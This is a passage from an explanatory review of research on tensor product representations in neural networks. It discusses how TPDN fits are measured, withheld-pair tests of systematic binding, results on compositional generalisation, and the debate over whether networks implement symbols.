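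With *f* = (1, 2, 0) and *r* = (1, 0, 3), the table has the rows (1, 0, 3), (2, 0, 6) and (0, 0, 0), and both calculations give (7, 2, 3). Multiplying by a matrix before or after adding up the pairs gives the same result, so a list coded with circular convolution is a linearly transformed TPR with this matrix as *M*. A list coded with the elementwise product is also a linearly transformed TPR, and its matrix keeps only the diagonal cells.

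According to McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of this kind. A TPDN can therefore fit a network that uses any of them, but the fit doesn't show which one. They don't regard this as a problem, since their hypothesis concerns only what these schemes share, which is multiplying fillers by roles and adding up the results.

One could try to settle the question by building other operations into the TPDN, as McCoy, Linzen and colleagues did for the network that reverses digits. The elementwise product did much worse than the tensor product with vectors of length 20 but equally well with length 60. The improvement need not reveal anything about the network, because ten digits and six right-to-left positions make 60 pairs. Suppose the 60 entries are divided into six blocks of ten, each role vector is 1 in its own block and 0 elsewhere, and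 each digit's vector is 1 at the digit's own place in every block and 0 elsewhere. The product of any digit and role then has a single 1, in an entry that no other pair uses, and *M* can map that to any contribution. At this length the elementwise product can therefore reproduce everything that a tensor product with right-to-left roles can. At length 20 it gives *M* only 20 numbers, whereas the tensor product gives 400, so the elementwise product probably did worse there because it had too little capacity.

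The operations do differ in how well they handle many pairs stored in one vector. Pence and colleagues explain that unbinding one pair from a compressed sum leaves noise from the others, which grows with the square root of the ratio of pairs to vector length. With 1,000 pairs in 128 numbers, the signal is only about a third as strong as the noise. With six letters in 64 numbers, the noise would be about a third as strong as the signal, if the vectors behaved like random ones. Even a compressed scheme therefore leaves the letters fairly easy to read at these list lengths, and a network gains little by using one operation rather than another.

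### When the measures disagree

Squared error, R² and substitution accuracy can rank the same fits differently. Suppose a network's vectors have two entries. The entry *x* varies a lot, with a variance of 100, but the decoder ignores it. The entry *y* is 1 or −1 equally often, and it alone decides the output. Compare a TPDN that reproduces only *x* with one that reproduces only *y*:

| The TPDN reproduces | R² | R² after rescaling both entries to variance 1 | Substitution accuracy |
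|---|---|---|---|
| only *x* | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 (guessing) |
| only *y* | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

R² depends most on how well a fit reproduces the parts of the vector that vary most, while substitution accuracy depends on how well it reproduces the parts the decoder uses. R² also depends on the scale of each entry, which is why McCoy, Soulos and colleagues rescaled the vectors of language models before fitting. A linear map can undo the rescaling, but when no TPDN fits perfectly, the scaling affects which entries the TPDN reproduces well, because all the entries share the same filler and role vectors.

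The sorting networks from 2019 may be a case of such a disagreement between squared error and substitution accuracy. On the three designs with tree decoders, bidirectional roles had substitution accuracies of 0.18 to 0.21, below the 0.25 to 0.28 for bag-of-words, even though bidirectional roles can imitate a bag of words exactly. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues write that bidirectional roles are guaranteed to do at least as well as either one-way scheme, but the guarantee covers only the squared error on the training data, and only if the fitting finds the best solution. A TPDN with more roles could reduce the squared error by capturing variation that the decoder doesn't use, and become less accurate on the variation that the decoder does use. The fitting may also have missed the best solution. The squared errors would show which happened, but the paper reports only substitution accuracies for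 these networks.

Substitution accuracy also has a problem with scale, because a string counts as correct only if every digit is right. On the copying networks with a bidirectional encoder and decoder, which became the standard example of a failed fit, the best score any scheme achieved was 0.18. The strings average 5.2 digits, so if errors fell on digits independently, a TPDN would reach that score by getting about 72% of digits right. The networks' own score of 0.83 would correspond to about 97%. Errors are probably not independent, and McCoy, Linzen and colleagues didn't publish scores per digit, so 72% is only a rough guess. But a score of 0.18 is compatible with a TPR that describes much of the code and misses something important. Reporting accuracy per digit as well as per string would make the poor fits much easier to interpret.

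Substitution accuracy can also overstate how well the TPDN fits the network, because the TPDN builds its vectors from the correct input, while the network's own vectors may contain mistakes.

### Regular inputs and hand-written roles

In 2019 McCoy, Linzen and colleagues described having to choose the role scheme in advance as a limitation. By 2026 this was a deliberate choice. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues separate the question of which features a network's vectors contain from the question of how the vectors represent them. They want to answer only the second, so they pick tasks in which the relevant positions seem clear. Zhang and McCoy give the same reason for using fixed-length number sequences and sentences with a fixed frame, and add that knowing the features in advance makes it easier to score probes.

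This is a reasonable answer to the problem of the three codes. If the analyst already knows the roles, a poor fit is evidence against the TPR, not against the choice of roles. But for language models, the main evidence for the chosen roles is that they fit.

Distinguishing role schemes requires sentences of varying structure, like the complex sentences in the period experiment, but testing a withheld role-filler pair requires sentences of fixed structure. Suppose researchers remove every sentence with *doctor* as the subject from the TPDN's training data, but *doctor* still occurs as the object of a preposition in places that a subject can also occupy. If the network's roles partly reflect word order, those sentences give the TPDN information about the withheld pair. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues therefore used fixed frames for these tests on language models. As a result, the tests can show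 whether roles combine freely with words, but not which roles they are.

Writing roles by hand is also laborious. In the code task, one role is "third token inside the definition of *alter*, where *alter* is the second function in the prompt", and brackets and other formatting need roles too. Ordinary prose has no such list of roles, and McCoy, Soulos and colleagues expect that broader inputs will require a version of the method that finds fillers and roles automatically.

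They state that they aim only to show that a network uses a TPR, not to identify which one. Their conclusions sometimes go further, such as that the role-filler pairs in GPT-OSS correspond to elements of task-specific structure, or that the periods mainly encode word order. The poor fit of syntactic roles is good evidence that those roles alone don't describe the periods. The close fit of bidirectional roles is weaker evidence about the periods, because a scheme that distinguishes fewer positions might fit just as well.

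With any choice of roles, the method describes the structure of a network's vectors but not how the network produces them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues list three open problems: how networks build these vectors without an operation that computes tensor products, how later parts of a network process them, and how the structure develops during training.

A unidirectional GRU's hidden state after each letter is also its final vector for the list so far. According to a bidirectional TPDN, the vector after Q M contains Q in the role (0, 1) and M in the role (1, 0). When the GRU reads Z, it has to change these to Q in (0, 2) and M in (1, 1), and add Z in (2, 0). The fit therefore specifies what the GRU's update must do at every step, including changing the contribution of every letter already stored, but it doesn't show how the gates do it.

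## Whether roles and fillers combine systematically, and what that says about symbols

A TPDN with long enough vectors fits a network closely whether the network builds *cats*-as-subject from shared vectors for the word and the role or stores the combination as a single unit. To distinguish these cases, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues tested TPDNs on filler-role combinations that were not in the fitting data.

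### Predicting a missing combination

Recall the numeral code, in which a letter counts ten times as much in the first place of a two-letter string as in the second. Add a letter C with the value 3, and suppose that none of the strings in the fitting data begins with A. The TPDN then has evidence about five of the six contributions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | ? | 20 | 30 |
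| Second place | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the filler and role vectors have one entry each, every cell must be a letter's number times a place's number. The top row is then a multiple of the bottom row, so the missing cell is 10, which is correct. With filler vectors of length three and role vectors of length two, the TPDN can set each cell independently. It fits the five known cells equally well, but the data don't determine the sixth, which depends on the TPDN's random starting values.

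If the network had stored six unrelated numbers, the short TPDN could not fit even the known cells, and the long one would have no basis for predicting the missing cell. A correct prediction therefore requires both a systematic code in the network and a TPDN compact enough to capture it.

### Which pairs the researchers withheld

The letter lists used to train the TPDN never had A in first place, B in second place, and so on up to F in sixth place. The researchers applied the same rule from the other end, so F never came last in a list of any length and E never came second to last, because shorter lists could otherwise have leaked information about the withheld pairs. The test lists all had six letters and contained between one and four withheld pairs.

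The period-vector experiments used lists of five nouns and sentences with the frame *The NOUN VERBED the NOUN, and the NOUN VERBED the NOUN*. The fitting data excluded ten nouns from each noun position in the sentences and twenty from each position in the lists. The GPT-OSS experiments limited each task to a few fixed patterns. In arithmetic, for example, the first number was never 1, 2 or 3, the second was never 4, 5 or 6, and the third was never 7, 8 or 9, with or without a minus sign.

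The restrictions applied only to the TPDN's data. The networks had trained without them, so the test concerns how a network arranges its vectors for combinations from its own training.

### The chance baseline

A TPDN can score well on withheld pairs by elimination, even if the network stores every pair as a separate unit. Take the list A K C D P W, in which A, C and D are in places that the TPDN has never seen them occupy. It knows the vectors for K in second place, P in fifth and W in sixth. If the decoder also somehow learns that the remaining letters are A, C and D, it has three letters for three empty places. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange them, and only one is right, so guessing succeeds one time in six. With *n* withheld pairs the chance is

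$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

| Withheld pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of guessing right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.008 |

With one withheld pair, only one letter and one position remain, so a perfect score is not evidence of systematic binding. The test can provide such evidence only with two or more withheld pairs, and it becomes much stronger with each additional pair. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues count a network as systematic if the TPDN clearly beats the baseline for some values of *n*.

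The baseline is generous because it assumes the decoder can identify the leftover letters even after the TPDN has added meaningless numbers to the vector. If the decoder instead guessed each missing filler from the whole vocabulary, the baseline would be close to zero.

### Why the fits needed a penalty

Many of the TPDNs were large enough to store each pair separately, like the long TPDN in the toy example. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the length of the vectors:

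$$\text{squared error} + \lambda\left(\sum_k \sqrt{\sum_f f_k^2} + \sum_k \sqrt{\sum_r r_k^2}\right)$$

Here *k* runs over the entries of a vector, and the inner sums run over all the fillers or all the roles. The penalty favours solutions in which some entries are zero in every filler vector or every role vector, which has the same effect as using shorter vectors. The TPDN can therefore learn a suitable length, whereas a length fixed in advance might be too short for it to fit the network.

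To choose λ, the researchers set aside some withheld pairs that they did not use in the final test. These are scores on those pairs:

| Vectors | Withheld pairs | Chance | Without penalty | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying letters | 2 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| GRU, interleaving | 2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Bottleneck Transformer, interleaving | 2 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-27b, period | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
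| Llama-3.1-8b, period | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2-13B, period | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS, code | 2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS, each grammar task | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores in the last column are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose λ to maximise them. The paper labels the period scores "sentences", but these scores almost certainly belong to the lists of five nouns, since the paper's sentences had only four noun positions and its appendix describes a search on lists.

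Without the penalty, the TPDNs for the period vectors never got a list with five withheld nouns right, and with it they got nearly nine in ten. The grammar tasks needed no penalty. Their sentences had 19 words, which makes at least 190 paired roles, but the role vectors had 50 entries, so those TPDNs were probably too small to store every pair separately and had to share parts from the start.

### Results and exceptions

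In the final test, TPDNs beat the baseline for larger numbers of withheld pairs on almost every network that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues examined. Among the letter networks, eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task scored well above it on average. Some stayed close to perfect however many pairs were withheld. Others varied widely across the ten runs, which can make the average misleading. An average of 0.5 could mean that every run generalised half the time, or that five runs generalised perfectly and five not at all.

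The exception is the ordinary Transformer trained to interleave. This is odd because each of its vectors holds a single letter, which makes it one of the easy cases. On the pairs used to choose λ, which involved only B and E, TPDNs had scored 1.0 on the same kind of network without any penalty. The failure therefore depends on which letters and places the researchers withheld, and they don't explain it.

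For the period vectors, generalisation was well above the baseline in all seven language models, except in the first layer, where it was sometimes at or below the baseline. A weak result there is unsurprising, because the period's vector has had only one chance to take in information from the other words.

GPT-OSS beat the baseline on every task except arithmetic, where the baseline is too low. If the two leftover digits are multiplied together, as the first two are in 2 * 5 + 7, swapping them leaves the answer unchanged. With two withheld digits this happens in about a third of cases, so guessing should succeed about two thirds of the time, not half, and the 0.43 in the table is further below chance than it looks. The code task has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its last line uses only one of the two lists.

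One possible reason is that there are only ten digits. After the researchers withheld three from a position, the TPDN had seven fillers from which to learn what that position does, compared with dozens of nouns in the other experiments. GPT-OSS may also encode numbers differently depending on their place in the calculation. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so we lack evidence for systematic binding in arithmetic, even though the ordinary fits and the edits worked well.

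### Two networks with known codes

A TPDN can predict a combination it has never seen only if the network encodes that combination in a way related to the ones the TPDN has seen. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues checked this on two networks whose codes they had built themselves. One network's encoder was a TPR. The other's had a separate random vector for each letter in each position, and it added up the vectors that matched the input. The researchers left both encoders at their random starting values and trained only the decoders, because training the encoders might have arranged the separate vectors systematically.

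Both networks copied more than 99% of lists in all ten runs. TPDNs fitted both networks well on test lists without withheld pairs. On lists with withheld pairs, they still fitted the network with a TPR but failed completely on the one with separate vectors. A good fit on ordinary test lists therefore doesn't show that a network binds systematically, as the Othello control with random vectors had also suggested. The penalty also doesn't create generalisation when the network has no shared parts.

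A trained network could lie between these two extremes. Each pair's vector might consist of a systematic part that follows from the filler and the role, plus a part specific to that pair. The decoder still gives the right answer as long as the pair-specific part is too small to make one letter look like another. A high score on withheld pairs therefore shows that the systematic part is large enough to identify the filler, but it doesn't rule out a pair-specific part.

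Passing the test also doesn't show that the model multiplies roles and fillers. If a token's vector is the word's vector plus a mark, as in Feng and Steinhardt's account, adding the two predicts an unseen combination. Plain addition would lose the order in a vector that holds a whole list, so the results on the GRUs and the periods suggest something closer to a tensor product.

### Systematic vectors and unsystematic behaviour

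Philosophers of language met the same problem. The review *From Frege to chatGPT* describes Gareth Evans's 1985 example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form one hundred sentences. One speaker may know the twenty words and how to combine them, while another has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, but both behave identically on the hundred sentences. Evans thought one could distinguish them by looking for the structure in their internal states, or by teaching them a sentence with a new name and testing whether they understood that name with the other predicates.

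The withheld-pair test examines a network's internal states, so it doesn't show that the network would pass Evans's behavioural test. Many networks have failed similar behavioural tests. In 2020 Kim and Linzen published COGS, a dataset for training networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In one part, *hedgehog* is always a subject in the training sentences, as in *A hedgehog ate the cake*, but an object in the test sentences, as in *The baby liked the hedgehog*. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues note that the networks often made errors on such sentences, although a TPR should make this kind of recombination easy.

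*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reports that Transformers now get close to 100% in many of the COGS cases that put a known word in a new position. Small Transformers trained only on COGS still do poorly when a known phrase appears in a new position. In the training sentences, prepositional phrases appear inside objects, as in *Noah ate the cake on the plate*, but never inside subjects. Accuracy is 0% on test sentences like *The pizza in the oven burned*.

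Moisio and colleagues, following a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues, added phrases such as *a man painting the spaceship* to the training data:

| Where the added phrases occur | Logical notation for them | Accuracy on the new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | | 0.0% |
| Subjects only | their own | 0.2% |
| Subjects and objects | their own | 32.0% |
| Subjects only | same as prepositional phrases | 81.8% |
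| Subjects and objects | same as prepositional phrases | 83.8% |

In the last two rows *painting* works like one more preposition, so the network has in effect seen the structure it needs. The 32.0% result is more interesting, although it varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 17.6 points). Here the added phrases share the object position with prepositional phrases and also occur in subjects. Moisio and colleagues think this helps the network infer that all noun phrases are interchangeable. In their view, a network generalises to a new structure if its training data contain enough different structures of the same type. In a related experiment, adding 60% more sentences of the old kinds did not raise accuracy, which was 2.1% before and 1.7% after.

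Larger models have much more variety in their training data. Moisio and colleagues cite work by Jabbar and colleagues (2025) in which pretrained language models had no trouble with the prepositional phrases, though these models had probably seen many such subjects in training. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out that large language models can combine things that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, such as a Shakespearean poem and a proof that there are infinitely many primes. They say the gap between networks and people in compositional behaviour is "smaller than ever before" but still exists. For example, capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can make a model respond unsafely to a dangerous request.

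Other recent work is less encouraging. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) describes large language models as unreliable on new combinations of familiar components, though its own experiments are on COGS. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that Transformers score above 70% on the hardest parts of SCAN and COGS with meta-learning, in which a network practises generalising on many small problems. Methods with near-perfect scores need extra training data or special designs that nobody has shown to work at scale.

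### The lookup-table explanation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional vectors only for the combinations it has seen in training. Their example is word2vec, the 2013 model behind the analogy between *king* and *queen*, which is a table with one adjustable vector per word. If *queen* never occurs in the training text, its vector keeps its initial value and the analogy fails. The table is compositional for all the words it has learned, but it can't handle new ones.

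This shows that systematic vectors don't guarantee systematic behaviour. It is less clear whether it explains the behaviour of these networks, and McCoy, Soulos and colleagues leave that to future work. A GRU or a Transformer computes a vector for *hedgehog*-as-object rather than looking one up, and it uses the same parameters for every other object, so it would be surprising if nothing carried over from *dog* to *hedgehog*.

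The explanation also covers only new pairs of roles and fillers. *The pizza in the oven burned* is difficult because it contains a new role, that of a noun inside a phrase that modifies the subject. A TPDN with one vector per role has no vector for a role missing from its training data, so the withheld-pair test couldn't have covered this case. A TPR would predict success only if it built that role out of smaller ones, such as "inside a prepositional phrase" and "part of the subject", and none of the fitted TPDNs does this. Systematic binding of words to familiar roles would therefore predict success with new words in old positions, where Transformers now mostly succeed, but it makes no prediction about new structures, where small Transformers fail.

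An experiment could test the lookup-table idea directly by withholding some letter-position pairs from the network's training, fitting a TPDN to the familiar pairs, and comparing the TPDN's prediction for a withheld pair with the vector the network produces. If the two vectors differ and the decoder answers correctly only when given the prediction, the encoder failed to extend its code to the new pair. If they agree and the network still answers incorrectly, the decoder never learned to decode that part of the code.

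Some evidence links compositional representations to compositional behaviour. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that a measure of compositional structure in a Transformer's vectors predicts how well it generalises, and that rewarding this structure during training improves generalisation. Moisio and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that compositional representations are necessary for compositional behaviour but not sufficient.

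### Three views of symbols

These results bear on the old dispute about whether neural networks replace symbols or implement them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues distinguish three positions.

Eliminativism is the view that the success of neural networks lets us drop symbols from theories of the mind. On this view, symbolic descriptions such as grammars may be useful summaries, but they don't reflect what happens inside the mind. The view goes back to work by Rumelhart, McClelland and others in the 1980s.

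Implementationalism is the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only if it contains one. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued for this in 1988. Anyone who understands *dogs chase cats* can also understand *cats chase dogs*, and a system that operates on symbols has this property by design. A network might happen to have it, but its design guarantees it only if the network implements a symbol system.

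Limitivism is Smolensky's view, also from 1988, that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but never quite reach them.

The findings challenge eliminativism most. Nobody built tensor products into these networks, yet replacing most of GPT-OSS's input vectors with fitted TPRs lowers accuracy by at most 2.36 points on any of six tasks. The edits and the withheld pairs make it hard to dismiss this structure as a loose summary. An eliminativist can reply that the researchers chose tasks that a short program could solve perfectly, so any system that solves them must look symbolic. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only such domains, and that networks outperform all known symbolic methods on natural language, where much of the structure is a matter of degree.

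Implementationalists can point to the letter networks, where replacing the whole encoder with a TPDN made almost no difference. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a guarantee of systematicity, and a learned TPR doesn't provide one. The digit copiers with bidirectional decoders did their task fairly well without any TPR that researchers could find, and the failures on COGS are the kind a true symbol system wouldn't have. The TPDN also describes only a network's vectors, so showing that a network implements a symbol system would require showing that it processes those vectors by symbolic rules.

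McCoy, Soulos and colleagues choose limitivism because the fits are usually very good but not perfect. They cite the average success rate of 0.903 for the edits in GPT-OSS. As more direct evidence, they cite a decoder that read the fitted period vectors of complex sentences more accurately than the real ones. The deviations might be noise, or they might be useful, for instance by letting one system handle both strict rules and the fuzzier regularities of language.

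### Symbols in the data or in the network

Griffiths and colleagues argue that grammar, logic and code belong mainly to what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves. Marr's algorithmic level describes the procedure and representations the system uses to solve it. For a bird, aerodynamics explains why it can fly, and feathers and muscles explain how. Griffiths and colleagues hold that language models behave as if they used symbols because people produced the training data with symbolic systems, and that such behaviour no longer counts as evidence for symbols inside the human mind.

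The 2025 and 2026 papers are compatible, and McCoy is an author of both. In the 2025 paper, Griffiths and colleagues write that support for symbols at the algorithmic level would need new kinds of evidence, or a better understanding of how networks might implement symbolic systems. The TPDN results are evidence of that kind, so McCoy, Soulos and colleagues claim in the 2026 paper that symbols matter in a network's internal processing as well as in its training.

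The two claims are compatible, and the sorting experiments support the earlier one. Network designs that encoded positions when they had to copy a list were much better described by a bag of words when they only had to sort it. The structure therefore seems to come from the problem rather than the network, so the results provide little evidence about whether people are born with symbols. They show that a learner without built-in symbols can acquire something like them, but language models need orders of magnitude more words than a child hears.

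In *From Frege to chatGPT*, Russin and colleagues ask whether modern networks have achieved "genuine compositionality by non-classical means". A learned TPR is a good candidate, since its parts are separable and have their own effects, though no single unit represents any of them. Russin and colleagues point out that a compositional description explains behaviour only if the system really uses it. The edits are evidence that it does, but a good fit alone is not. Russin and colleagues also emphasise meta-learning, and suggest that training on huge amounts of text may work in a similar way. Griffiths and colleagues add that people aren't perfectly systematic either, so a model of human thought need not be a perfect symbol system.

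### What an average of 0.903 can settle

The average covers 3,100 edits, so its sampling error is only about half a percentage point. The shortfall of nearly ten points is therefore real, but the average alone doesn't show what causes it.

Some of the shortfall may come from GPT-OSS's ordinary mistakes, most of which occur on syllogisms. If the edits were spread evenly over the six tasks and could succeed no more often than the model answers unedited questions correctly, even a model that followed a TPR exactly would average between 0.92 and 0.95. That would leave only two to five points to explain. But if the researchers edited only questions that GPT-OSS had answered correctly, the whole shortfall needs another cause. One possible cause is imperfect filler and role vectors in the TPDN, which would not be evidence about the model itself.

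A higher average wouldn't prove that the network implements symbols exactly either. Small deviations in GPT-OSS's vectors disappear when it picks the most likely token. Some of the edits succeeded every time, and the vectors in those edits may deviate from a TPR as much as the rest. So the average of 0.903 is strong evidence that the fitted structure affects the model's answers, which counts against eliminativism, but it doesn't distinguish a network that implements symbols exactly from one that approximates them.

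Limitivism would be easier to test if its supporters said which limit they mean. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues leave this open and list several candidates, including unlimited training, unlimited network size and vanishing noise. Each implies a prediction. If the limit is one of training or size, edits should succeed more often in later snapshots or larger versions of the same model. The Pythia models would suit this test because they were released in many sizes and at many stages of training. One could also check whether failed edits depend on the words involved. A symbol system treats *doctor* and *lawyer* alike in the same role, so if edits fail more often when they produce an implausible sentence, neither noise nor a poorly fitted TPDN would easily explain that deviation from symbolic behavior.
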